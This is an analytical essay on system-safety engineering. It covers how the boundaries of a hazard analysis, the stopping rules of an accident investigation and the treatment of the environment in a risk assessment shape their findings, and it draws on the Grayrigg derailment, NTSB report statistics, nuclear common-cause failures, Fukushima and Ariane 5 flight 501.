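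Leveson describes the same effect in spacecraft launches. A launch hazard might be controllable through the design of the spacecraft, the launch site, the launch procedures or the launch control system. Engineers who put only the spacecraft inside the boundary have to control the hazard through the spacecraft's design alone, and may have to accept worse compromises than if they could also change the launch site.

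Separate boundaries can also leave a problem that neither designer can solve alone. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and controllers on the ground also give pilots instructions to prevent collisions. In July 2002, the system and a controller gave conflicting advice to pilots over Überlingen in Germany, and two aircraft collided. Leveson says that inadequate handling of the overlapping responsibilities contributed to the accident. Her list of hazards for the avoidance system includes interference with a controller's safety instructions. But a rule about which advice pilots should follow has to cover the system, the controllers and the pilots, so someone has to analyse all three as one system.

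*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* compares official risk assessments with wider analyses by Leveson's group. The 2012 official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter concentrated on component failures and often assumed that the crew would respond correctly. It rated a loss of the displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. The group's analysis, which allowed for crews misunderstanding what the aircraft is doing, found realistic ways for each of the supposedly improbable failures to happen. It also included the communication breakdown that led to the 1994 shooting down of two Black Hawks over Iraq, which the official assessment left out. Identifying that breakdown two decades later is weak evidence that the wider analysis can predict accidents, but it is strange that the official assessment omitted it.

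In this comparison only the estimate of the risk changes. The risk itself changes only if someone acts on the estimate or fails to act on it, and Leveson describes one case where that may have happened. The official assessment of a naval vessel's computerised positioning system had similar gaps, and usually left out how the surroundings affect the chance of a loss. The vessel went into service based on that assessment, and nobody used the wider analysis. Within two months the vessel had collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the accident sounds like one of the scenarios in the wider analysis. However, she developed the method she is defending and describes her evidence as anecdotal, and the two analyses differed in more than their boundaries. The case therefore shows how a narrow analysis could leave a risk in place, but it is weak evidence that a wider boundary would have prevented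 the collision.

Leveson also writes that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only a set that the stakeholders agree is important to avoid. The US Department of Defense, for example, tells makers of nuclear weapons which four hazards to consider. Agreement seems too weak a test for a list of hazards, though it may be enough to decide which losses matter. The contractor and the client could agree to avoid "worker inside, valve open", put an excellent valve in the tank, and still have about four-fifths as many floods as before.

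## Where should an accident investigation stop?

Suppose the tank does flood while the worker is inside, and an investigator has to find out why. The contractor opened the valve without knowing that the pump was running. The client had not mentioned the pump because the contract did not require it, and the contract did not require it because someone had copied the text from an older contract. The investigator can ask why again after every answer, so an investigation needs a limit on how far back it goes, just as a hazard analysis needs a boundary around the people and equipment it covers.

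In *Definitions and Terminology*, Ladkin defines a *stopping rule* as an explicit criterion for ending the search for the causes of a given factor. He considers a rule of this kind unavoidable because nobody can use an analysis that never ends. Rasmussen likewise argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying an accident's causes afterwards depends on a pragmatic rule about when to stop.

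### Where investigators stop in practice

In 1990 Rasmussen described where people stop investigating an accident if nobody has given them a rule for stopping. They stop when they run out of information, when they reach an event that is abnormal but familiar enough to accept as an explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. What is familiar or fixable depends on the investigator, so a training officer and a software engineer could study the same crash and be satisfied with stopping in different places.

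A mistake by the person at the controls often meets all of these conditions. It is hard to find out what someone was thinking, everyone knows what it is like to forget something, and retraining is always available as a remedy. According to *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on errors and badly designed devices, the search for causes typically stops at a human operator, and the device's records can encourage this. Suppose a nurse mistypes a dose and corrects it, but the infusion pump mishandles the correction. The log will then show the wrong dose as the nurse's instruction.

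Students of safety now learn that accidents have many interacting causes, but Holden (2009), in *People or systems?*, argued that person-centred approaches still prevail in safety management. The claim that human error accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents and serious incidents also persists, as in the opening of *Internal and external risk factors analysis on pilot precondition in Indonesia*.

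In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson tested the complaint that investigators stop as soon as they find someone to blame. They each separately classified every cause that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named in the 114 major accident reports it adopted from 1996 to 2004. If the complaint were true, many reports would name individuals and no organisations. The table gives a range where their counts differed.

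| Type of accident | Reports | Cite individuals but no organisation | Cite organisations but no individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30 | 9 | 7–8 |
| Rail | 28 | 3–5 | 7–9 |
| Highway | 21 | 0 | 3–4 |
| Marine | 16 | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| Pipeline | 11 | 0 | 5–8 |
| Hazardous materials | 8 | 0 | 4–5 |
| All | 114 | 15–16 | 33–40 |

About half of all the causes were organisational and just under a third were individual, even though Holloway and Johnson had counted maintenance errors as individual to avoid favouring their own conclusion. They concluded that the complaint is false for these investigations. Their conclusion seems right overall, but less so for aviation, where nine of thirty reports named individuals and no organisation, compared with six or seven of eighty-four for other kinds of transport.

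Investigators can also stop early by naming an organisation as a cause. After a 2002 bus crash in New York State, the NTSB listed among the causes a driver who had fallen asleep and two companies that had not supervised their drivers adequately. Like falling asleep, inadequate oversight is a familiar, abnormal event with an obvious remedy, but naming it does not explain why the oversight was inadequate.

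Holloway and Johnson deliberately left out the Board's shorter reports on lesser accidents, where investigators may well stop sooner. *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents* sorted 698 American helicopter accidents by the NTSB's findings and attributed 62 per cent to pilot error and 14 per cent to maintenance and inspection. But it used only four categories: operational, airworthiness, maintenance and unknown. None of these covers a company's management or a regulator, so we can't tell from the 62 per cent whether the investigators or the researchers stopped at the pilot.

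### A derailment at Grayrigg

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed near Grayrigg, in north-west England, as it ran over a set of points, the movable rails that divert trains from one track to another. All nine vehicles left the track and eight went down an embankment. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the UK's independent rail investigator, published a long report. Underwood and Waterson (2013) later reanalysed it in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*.

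Metal stretcher bars hold the two movable rails of a set of points the right distance apart. At Grayrigg all the bars had failed, one after another. The RAIB concluded that three factors had combined. A joint on one bar came apart. A gap between a movable rail and the fixed rail beside it was too wide, so passing wheels struck the movable rail and shook the other bars until they broke. An inspection due on 18 February, which should have revealed the damage, was missed.

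The local track section manager had volunteered to combine that inspection with one of his own. There were too few staff, and a 2005 policy change had restricted access to the track, which left little time for inspections in the short winter days. He forgot to check the points. No one at the next day's review meeting noticed, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete. Among the underlying causes, the RAIB found that Network Rail, which manages Britain's railway tracks, did not fully understand what maintenance the points needed and had underestimated the risks of their design.

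### What the counterfactual test can decide

Ladkin calls a diagram of such an explanation a *causal-factor graph*. The analyst starts with the accident and lists the factors it depended on until the list is enough to bring it about. The analyst then does the same for each factor on the list, and so on for as long as anyone wishes. Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, describes two tests for building a graph like this. In the first, the *Counterfactual Test*, A is a necessary causal factor of B if

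had A not occurred, B would not have occurred

The analyst imagines a world as similar as possible to the real one, but without A. The second is the *Causal Completeness Test*. If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ have all passed the first test for B, the list is complete if

had B not occurred, at least one of A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ would not have occurred

The first test can exclude many factors. The RAIB concluded that the weather, the condition of the train and the driver's actions had no bearing on the derailment, so they don't belong in the graph. The missed inspection belongs if an inspector would have seen the damage. That is not certain. The joint had already failed once and been renewed on 7 January, and it failed again some time in the next five weeks. Five routine checks between 14 January and 11 February reported no defects, and loose nuts on the bars were hard to see. By 18 February a second bar may also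 have been coming loose, which makes the RAIB's conclusion about the inspection reasonable, but it is still a judgement about what an inspector would have found.

The Counterfactual Test can also miss causes. If two people each leave a tap running and either tap would have flooded the room, neither tap passes the test, because the flood would have happened without it. The second test helps the analyst notice that the flood has no listed cause. The analyst can then add "at least one tap was running", which passes the Counterfactual Test.

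Neither test limits how far back to look. The derailment depended on the missed inspection, which may have depended on the 2005 access policy. The derailment also depended on the Victorian engineers who built a railway over these hills. The completeness test can show that a list of causes for the missed inspection is too short, but not whether analysts should look for those causes at all. Analysts who applied the test to every item in the graph would never finish, because there would always be items at the edge with no listed causes, and these would fail. Ladkin therefore tells analysts to use the test with a stopping rule.

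They also need what he calls a *factor-identification rule*, an explicit method for choosing which facts to consider, because nobody can test every fact. Each pair of stopping and factor-identification rules gives its own causal graph of the accident. The table shows how changing only the stopping rule changes the explanation of the missed inspection.

| Stop on reaching | Where this branch of the explanation ends |
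|---|---|
| a person's mistake | the manager forgot the points |
| the conditions he was working in | few staff and little time on the track |
| a decision by the company | the access policy of 2005 |
| something nobody decides | the length of a February day |

All the rows are compatible with one another. Ladkin defines a *root cause* as a necessary causal factor that has no earlier causal factor under the stopping rule. So someone who calls the manager's forgetfulness the root cause of the derailment is also reporting where they stopped looking for causes.

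Ladkin says a pair of rules determines a unique causal history, which is true in principle, but two careful people can apply the same rules differently. Holloway and Johnson extracted 85 and 95 causes from the same 21 highway reports. In one report, the NTSB attributed a collision to a truck driver's inability to stop because of poorly maintained and inadequately inspected brakes. One researcher counted the inability to stop as a human error, while the other thought the NTSB had not accused the driver of anything.

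The purpose of an investigation affects the choice of stopping rule. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets engineering standards, defines root cause analysis as identifying a cause "so it can be removed". Ladkin objects that nobody can remove something that has already happened, and that some investigations are meant to assign responsibility instead. The definition is also weak because it builds in Rasmussen's third reason for stopping, so an analyst who aims to remove a cause may stop at the first removable one.

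### The same derailment under three methods

Underwood and Waterson applied three methods to the RAIB's report. The first was the model that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) uses in its investigations. It is a version of the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an organisation's defences are slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. ATSB investigators sort the factors that increased risk into five levels, from events and individual actions up to organisational influences. Underwood added a sixth level for the regulator, as the ATSB had sometimes done. His chart of Grayrigg has few individual actions and many local conditions and inadequate risk controls. Network Rail's approach to maintenance contributed to many of these inadequate controls, while the regulator appears to have made little difference.

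AcciMap, the second method, comes from Rasmussen. The analyst arranges decisions, actions and physical events on six levels, with government at the top and equipment at the bottom, and draws arrows from each factor to whatever it influenced. Waterson's map traces the derailment through five human activities, including the missed inspection, to decisions about track access by operational managers and about risk assessment higher in the company. The government level is blank because the RAIB's report contained nothing that belonged there.

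The third was the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), Leveson's theory of accidents, which is also the basis of her hazard analysis method, STPA. The analyst names the hazard, states the constraints that should have prevented it, and asks who was responsible for enforcing each one and why they failed. The analyst also uses responsibility to set the boundary. Network Rail was responsible for the points, while another company maintained the train. This is close to applying the control criterion after the event. The analysis took about twice as long as either of the others.

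| Method | Particular strength at Grayrigg | What it left out or left unclear | A remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATSB model | showed which risk controls were weak | who reported to whom, and what managers were not told | a standard for reusing nuts and bolts |
| AcciMap | linked managers' decisions to events on the track | government, and most missing feedback | more time on the track for inspections |
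| STAMP | showed who controlled what, and with what information | whether risk had grown since Network Rail took over in 2002 | training on the gap between the rails, and a way for signallers to detect failed points |

Underwood and Waterson made no recommendations because these were outside their study's scope, so the remedies are inferences from what each analysis recorded. An analyst could have reached most of these remedies with any of the three methods. For example, the ATSB chart also includes track access and training.

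The results are so similar partly because all three analyses used the same report. The investigators had already decided which witnesses to interview and how many years to go back. Underwood and Waterson say that a fuller analysis would have required the RAIB to widen the boundary of the system it was investigating and look further back. They suggest that it may have lacked the money or the evidence, or that its methods did not require the information. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about how a method would guide a live investigation, but better evidence that an investigation's scope limits everyone who later relies on its findings.

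To save effort, they also analysed only what happened before the derailment, so they did not examine why so many vehicles went down the embankment or why one passenger died and the others lived. In the New York bus crash, by contrast, the NTSB listed the lack of passenger restraints as a reason the crash was so severe, even though seat belts would not have kept the driver awake. An investigation that ends when the vehicle leaves the road or the rails explains why the accident happened, but only partly explains why it did so much harm.

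### What you look for is what you find

If scope limits findings, what investigators are told to look for matters. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals. All eight relied on what the paper calls complex linear models, and in general they covered human, technical and organisational factors, along with information. The paper argued that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its accident model, and that those causes typically become the specific problems to fix. A manual shows only what investigators are supposed to do, and a good investigator may go beyond it.

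A method can also have an implicit stopping rule. Ladkin describes a method from the nuclear industry, Safety through Organisational Learning, in which investigators have enough information once they have answered a checklist of questions. The questions come largely from experience with German-speaking nuclear operators, and Ladkin doubts that they would suit an airline crash. Another method, Multilinear Events Sequencing, hardly has a stopping rule, since the process ends when the analyst considers the information sufficient.

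The largest body of evidence on where analysts find causes comes from Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* The review found 73 journal articles, published between 1990 and July 2018, that used any of four methods to analyse accidents. Of these, 43 used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a list of categories based on Reason's model; 20 used AcciMap; six used STAMP; and four used Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, in which analysts study how ordinary variations in everyday work can combine to cause trouble.

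The developers of these methods wanted analysts to look at whole systems, including management and often government. But Hulme and colleagues found more contributory factors at the lower levels (equipment, staff and operating processes) than at the higher ones.

One explanation is that more does go wrong at the lower levels. A railway has thousands of nuts and bolts and only a few policies on track access, but one bad policy can affect a great many bolts, so the number of factors at a level is a poor guide to its importance. Another explanation is that analysts could only count what they had evidence and categories for. Well over half of the studies used the original HFACS, whose highest level is organisational influences, so it has no level for a regulator or a ministry. Analysts who work from somebody else's report, as Underwood and Waterson did, also inherit its gaps. The review can't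 separate these explanations. Researchers could do so by giving several teams the same accident and the same access to witnesses, but different instructions about how far up to look.

The causes investigators find may not determine what they recommend. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) studied what else shapes remedies. Earlier research had identified cognitive and political biases. Lundberg and colleagues point out that modern accident models include many more influences on people's work, but that researchers seldom apply these models to investigation itself. An investigator with a deadline and too few staff works under much the same constraints as the track section manager at Grayrigg.

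### Does a wider scope help anyone?

Investigators have good reasons to limit the scope of an investigation. A wider one costs more and takes longer, and its lessons may arrive too late to be useful. Critics also say that it divides responsibility among so many people that nobody is responsible, and that it produces advice nobody can act on, such as "improve the safety culture".

Ladkin offers some support for the complaint about advice. He says the factors on an AcciMap can be very abstract, so the countermeasures people derive from them are vague too. For example, a map of the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia lists "poor auditing" alongside "warm oil pump trip". It is much less clear what to do about the auditing than about the pump.

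However, the problem in the example is abstraction more than scope. "The 2005 access policy left inspectors too little time in winter" is a finding about management, and from it Network Rail knows exactly which document to reopen. "Staff should take more care" is about the person nearest the accident, but it is too vague to be of use to anybody. Investigators can look as far up the hierarchy as they like, provided that they specify in each recommendation who should do what and how to check that it was done.

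Contrary to the complaint about responsibility, holding a company's managers responsible need not excuse the person who forgot the inspection. A graph that includes the access policy still includes the forgotten inspection. Organisations can be punished too. For the Grayrigg derailment, which had organisational causes, Network Rail received the largest fine since the Office of Rail Regulation was created. But a wider analysis can also stop at a convenient culprit. According to Underwood and Waterson, Shorrock and colleagues warned in 2004 that people who apply the Swiss cheese model too rigidly may attribute an accident entirely to senior management and overlook the front line.

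An investigation meant to prevent accidents could sensibly stop tracing a chain of causes when the next step back would neither identify anyone new who could act nor change what the people already identified should do. At Grayrigg, an investigator following this rule would look past the manager's lapse to the access policy. The investigator would stop at the length of the day, which nobody can change, although somebody could change when inspections take place. The investigator would also leave out the Victorian engineers, who can no longer act on recommendations. For flight SQ006, the investigation would include Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO, which ICAO could reconsider, but not the Chinese civil war.

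The weakness of this rule, which Rasmussen saw in practice, is that people recognise the cures they already know. A maintenance engineer, for example, may not think of an access policy as something anyone could change. It would help if someone from outside the trade asked at each stopping point who could have made this different. The rule is also unsuitable for a court, or for a family that wants to know who decided what, because they may reasonably want to trace the accident back to causes that nobody can now fix.

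Recommendations can also address hazards outside the causal graph. Ladkin explains that ICAO's rules require investigators of airline accidents to report hazards unrelated to the accident and recommend what to do about them. Similarly, if an investigator of a derailment notices a cracked rail a mile from the wreckage, the crack fails the Counterfactual Test for the derailment, but someone should still repair it.

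### What evidence would settle it?

Holloway and Johnson counted the causes that investigators cited, and Hulme and colleagues compared the factors that analysts found. Neither result shows whether wider investigations prevent more accidents. Testing that would require comparing how often similar accidents recur after investigations of different scope.

A simple comparison of past cases would mislead, because the worst accidents tend to get the widest investigations. They also attract money, new managers and public attention, any of which might prevent a repetition. It would be fairer to assign the scope at random, but major accidents are too rare for that. Suppose a similar accident follows 10 per cent of narrow investigations within some fixed period, and only 5 per cent of wide ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance,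 a study would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

investigations in each group. The NTSB adopted 114 major reports in nine years, so at that rate it would need about 68 years to supply enough of them, even if wider investigations really did halve the number of repeated accidents.

Researchers could make faster progress by counting the faults that come before accidents. If loose stretcher bars turned up in 40 per cent of sets of points after narrow investigations and 20 per cent after wide ones, the same formula suggests that researchers would need to inspect about 80 sets in each group. They would actually need more, because points maintained by the same team tend to go wrong together. They would also need their own inspectors, because staff reports could be misleading. Underreporting of faults was part of the background to Grayrigg, and a good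 investigation might lead staff to report more faults even as the actual number fell.

Finding a comparison group is harder. If a narrow investigation leads one depot to retrain its staff, every other depot can serve as a comparison. But a wide investigation might lead Network Rail to rewrite its access policy for the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected depots. Researchers would then have to compare different railways, or persuade a company to introduce its new policy one region at a time, in random order.

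They should also look for the benefit beyond the accident site. Retraining one team might prevent a second derailment at Grayrigg as well as a new policy would, but supporters of a wide scope expect the policy to prevent more faults at other points, with other teams, where nothing has yet gone wrong. If the company carried out the wider recommendations and faults there fell no further than after a narrow investigation, the critics would have a strong case for stopping sooner.

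## How should a risk assessment treat the environment?

A risk assessment has to allow for everything outside the system boundary that could affect the outcome, including wind, floods and power cuts. Unlike an accident investigator, who can look up which way the wind was blowing, the analyst has to consider any wind that might blow. The analyst can leave the environment out, fix it as a set of stated operating conditions, assign probabilities to its possible states, or assume the worst.

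The choice can greatly change the answer. Take Leveson and Thomas's nuclear plant near a city. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a release each year, regardless of wind direction. The wind blows towards the city 20 per cent of the time. A release kills someone in the city with probability 0.9 if the wind is blowing that way, and 0.05 otherwise.

| Treatment | What the analyst does about the wind | Average result per million years |
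|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | stops at the release | 10 releases |
| Fix it | considers only winds that blow away from the city | 0.5 fatal releases |
| Assign probabilities | weights each wind by how often it blows | 2.2 fatal releases |
| Assume the worst | considers only winds that blow towards the city | 9 fatal releases |

The plant is the same in every row. A reader who sees only one of these numbers needs to know which treatment produced it.

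### How each treatment works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants into three levels, which formally mark how far an analysis extends. According to the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Level 1 estimates the frequency of damage to the reactor core, Level 2 the frequency of radioactive releases, and Level 3 the deaths and other consequences outside the plant. An analyst who stops at Level 2 may have considered storms and earthquakes as causes of a release, but has left out how the wind and the location of nearby people determine who is hurt.

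That is reasonable for comparing two cooling systems at the same site, but it makes the seriousness of a release hard to judge. The glossary has an entry for "large release" but no formal definition, because the Commission has never approved one. NRC staff have considered defining it by the deaths it would cause, or by the fraction of the core's contents that escapes. According to the glossary, the harm depends on population and weather, so a release that is large at one site might not be large at another.

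An analyst who treats the environment as fixed calculates the risk only for stated conditions. For example, a plant's operator might move damaged fuel only when the wind is blowing away from the city. This works if somebody checks the wind and can stop the job when it changes. An assumption that nobody lives within five kilometres is harder to maintain, since people tend to move closer to such plants over the years. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, calls a related problem "margin erosion" in its *Terms and Definitions*, meaning that the gap between what a plant can withstand and what its surroundings may do to it shrinks as conditions change.

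To assign probabilities, the analyst lists the possible environments and adds up their contributions:

P(loss) = Σₑ P(e) × P(loss given e)

Here e is one possible state of the environment, and Σₑ means adding the results for every state. For the invented plant, the yearly figure is 0.00001 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 2.2 in a million. The NRC's *External Events Risk Analysis* (2016), a training course, sets out the same calculation for earthquakes, fires and floods. The analyst multiplies each scenario's frequency by the probability that it would damage the core, then adds the products.

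The worst-case treatment replaces the sum with a maximum:

worst case = the largest P(loss given e), for any e in E

where E is the set of environments the analyst is willing to consider. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the worst case is never lower than the sum over the same environments. P(e) does not appear in this formula, which means that a wind that blows one day a year counts as much as one that blows every day.

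Leveson and Thomas don't calculate even this number, because the release is a hazard if any wind could carry radioactive material to the city. They also want designers to plan for failure, so that if a chemical plant does release something toxic, the operator can detect it and act.

### One flood, two generators

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, so plants have diesel generators to power the cooling if the grid fails. In a hypothetical plant with two generators, each fails when needed with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, both generators fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

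Now suppose there is a 0.001 probability that a flood has disabled both generators by the time the plant needs them. The two possible environments are "flood" and "no flood", so the sum is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

This is about eleven times the earlier figure. The difference comes from common-cause failure, since one flood stops both generators.

The flood raises each generator's probability of failure only from 0.01 to 0.011, a difference that would hardly show in maintenance records and that few test programmes would detect. Even an analyst who knew the 0.011 figure and squared it to estimate the chance that both fail would get 0.00012, still about nine times too low. Like the rare link between the two bits in the earlier example, the flood has almost no effect on an ordinary day but accounts for most of the risk.

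To get the right answer, the analyst has to treat the flood as one event that affects both generators. The NRC course does the first half of this in a fault tree, by replacing "generator A fails" with "generator A fails or a flood disables it". If the analyst does the same for generator B, using the same flood, the condition for losing both is

(A or F) and (B or F) = F or (A and B)

where A and B are the generators' own failures and F is the flood. On the right-hand side F appears once, so its probability no longer gets multiplied by itself.

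The shared cause can also be inside the system. The NRC glossary gives the example of bad fuel oil, which can stop every generator that burns it. In *What is System Safety?*, a computer opens one of the pressure tank's relief vents and an operator opens the other, but both rely on the same pressure sensor, so if it reads too low, neither vent opens. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a system to clear smoke after a battery malfunction. When a battery malfunctioned in 2013, it also shut down the unit that powered the smoke-clearing system.

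### Which events are internal?

American nuclear analysts traditionally sort the causes of accidents into internal and external events. "By historical convention", an industry standard that the NRC glossary quotes counts loss of offsite power, such as from a grid failure, as an internal event and a fire inside the plant as an external one, which is the reverse of what someone new to the subject would expect.

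Other NRC documents differ. The training course lists both among external events. The internal events volume of the NRC's handbook for its analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), covers loss of offsite power, while the companion volume on external events covers fires and floods inside the plant.

| Source | Loss of offsite power | Fire inside the plant | Flood inside the plant |
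|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quoted in the glossary | internal event | external event | a separate internal hazard |
| Training course | external event | external event | on the external list, though a standard for internal events covers it |
| Analysts' handbook | internal event | external event | external event |

The glossary uses "hazard" more broadly than Leveson does, for anything that could cause an undesired event leading to equipment damage. It classes fires inside the plant as internal hazards.

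The course treats external events separately for two reasons: they need specialised methods of analysis, and they can affect a wide area or several things at once. In the second respect, a fire in a cable room is more like an earthquake than a worn pump. So the classification is partly based on common causes, which is more useful than basing it on whether an event starts inside or outside the plant. But this doesn't explain why anyone would call loss of offsite power internal, since that also affects a great deal of equipment at once.

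According to the course, floods inside the plant are sometimes classed as internal events and sometimes as external events partly because of a timetable. In 1988 the NRC asked the owners of nuclear plants to look for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents. The NRC and the industry needed more time to agree on methods for external events, so the owners examined internal flooding first and most other external events about two years later.

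The labels "internal" and "external" can mislead people about where a risk comes from. The Idaho National Laboratory studies losses of offsite power for the NRC. Its *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2022) attributes 45 per cent of the losses at American plants from 2007 to 2021 to weather, and adds that losses of offsite power can make up most of the internal-event risk at some plants. At those plants, much of the "internal" risk may begin with a tornado or a lightning strike miles away. Anyone who adds an internal total to an external one also needs to check that floods inside the plant are counted in exactly one of them.

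### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running. According to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, they shut down automatically. The plant lost all grid power, and the emergency generators started as intended.

The tsunami then flooded many of the plant's power panels, and the generators stopped everywhere except at Unit 6. The three reactors that had been running lost their cooling systems one after another. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee reported waves more than 15 metres above the local reference level, while TEPCO put the tsunami's height at about 13 metres.

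The plant's designers had fixed the environment as a *design basis*, a set of events that the plant must withstand. TEPCO found that the shaking was nearly equal to what the design allowed for. The flood far exceeded the design basis. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, later concluded that flooding had knocked out one of Unit 1's emergency power systems. The cause matters because damage from the shaking would have called for a different remedy.

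The same earthquake cut off the grid and caused the tsunami that flooded the generators. An analyst who treated the two losses as independent would have multiplied their small probabilities and got too low a probability of losing both.

There was also reason to doubt the design assumption before the accident. Estimates of the possible tsunami height had risen, but TEPCO took no interim measures and the regulator of the time did not make it act promptly, according to an account of the International Atomic Energy Agency's findings published by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities. The generators, battery rooms and switchgear had no adequate protection against a tsunami. TEPCO could have protected them without knowing the exact height of the next wave. The American industry body INPO (2012) concluded that plants must also prepare for circumstances beyond their design basis.

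### Ariane 5 flight 501

The Fukushima plant had not moved, but conditions around it exceeded what had been assumed. Assumptions about an environment can also fail because people move the system to a new one.

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996. The flight was normal for 36 seconds. Then, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), both of the rocket's inertial reference systems, which track its movement, failed at the same time. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) records that the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at a height of roughly 3,700 metres.

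The fault was in a software routine that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. It calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and stored it in a space that could hold at most 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded this limit. According to RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, the value went outside the bounds planned for Ariane 4. The software responded to the error by shutting down the computer. Ariane 5 did not need the routine after lift-off, but it was still running because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4.

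The rocket carried two of these units so that one could take over if the other failed. A backup protects well against random electronic faults, which are unlikely to strike both units in the same minute. It did not help here because both units ran the same software on the same trajectory, and they failed within a fraction of a second of each other.

The rocket's trajectory was part of the software's environment. Successful Ariane 4 flights were evidence about the probability of failure on an Ariane 4 trajectory, but the engineers needed the probability of failure on an Ariane 5 trajectory, which was close to one. According to BTW Media, the specification for the inertial system left out Ariane 5's trajectory data, and engineers tested the rocket's control system with simulated readings instead of the real units. The software's new users did not check whether the conditions under which it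 had been safe still held.

### Leaving out small risks

No assessment can include everything, so analysts usually leave out an outside event if it seems to add negligible risk. In 1975 the NRC's Reactor Safety Study judged the risk from floods negligible because American plants could withstand the largest flood thought probable. The study did not consider floods that began inside a plant, although one had happened three years earlier at Quad Cities in Illinois. Somebody had accidentally closed a valve, a joint had burst, and water had rapidly filled a room containing pumps for several systems.

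The 1975 judgement was roughly right for most plants. When owners did examine internal flooding, they found that it typically contributed less than 10 per cent of the frequency of core damage. Still, the owners of 17 plants identified improvements to make. In some plants, doors opened in a direction that would let water spread into rooms full of safety equipment.

A numerical cut-off makes decisions to leave something out more consistent, but it relies on estimates that can be too low. The course suggests that an analyst might drop a flood scenario that would damage the core less than once in ten million years, then warns that the true figure could be once in 100,000 years if another failure occurs at the same time. For example, a scenario may look negligible because a backup pump would fail only once in a hundred attempts. If that pump is disassembled when the flood comes, core damage is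 a hundred times as likely.

A fixed cut-off can also become too high as plants become safer. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, who work for the reactor builder Westinghouse, explain that analysts of older plants typically dropped external hazards that contributed less than one core-damage accident per million years. Newer designs have internal-event risks at least ten times lower than older ones. Suppose internal events would damage a new plant's core 0.2 times per million years and solar flares 0.9 times. Solar flares are under the cut-off, so the analyst would leave out more than four-fifths of the risk.

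### When nobody knows the probability

A serious weakness of the sum over environments is that rare outside events leave few records. An estimate that looks precise can also be badly wrong. The maker of the aircraft batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries then malfunctioned within two weeks.

Old records may not help much in predicting the future either. INL's figure for weather is 45 per cent, up from 20 per cent in the twenty years before 2007. The share could have risen partly because other causes became rarer, but a plant that relied on the older figure would still have prepared for the wrong mix of causes.

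Inaccurate probabilities can still be good enough for a decision. Suppose the owner of the two hypothetical generators can afford either to add a third beside them or to move one uphill, where the flood cannot reach it. The new generator would also fail with probability 0.01. The table shows the probability of losing all the generators under each option if the owner's estimate of the flood's probability is ten times too high, correct or ten times too low.

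| Probability of the flood | Two side by side | Three side by side | One moved uphill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 |

The risk with the present arrangement varies about fifty-fold over this range, so nobody should quote it as a single figure. But to choose between the two options, the owner needs to know only whether the flood's probability is above 1 in 10,000. The options are about equally good at that probability, and moving a generator is better if the flood is any more likely.

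If the calculation leaves out the flood, a third generator appears to cut the risk a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.000001. An owner who relied on that calculation would probably buy the generator, but it would reduce the real risk by only about 9 per cent at the middle estimate.

As with the hidden link, none of this helps with an event nobody has thought of. Leaving it out of the sum amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

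### How bad is the worst case?

Assuming the worst avoids the need for probabilities, but the analyst must still decide which environments to include. A flood can always be a metre higher, and the training course's list of external events includes "extraterrestrial activities". If E contains every environment that physics allows, almost any system fails in the worst one.

Leveson and Thomas don't have to decide how strong the strongest possible wind is, because an ordinary breeze can carry a release to the city.

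The problem returns at the design stage. One constraint in their handbook is that an aircraft's airframe must hold together "under worst-case conditions". To choose the thickness of a wing spar, an engineer needs to know how violent the turbulence is in that worst case, just as the designer of a sea wall needs to know how high the water could rise.

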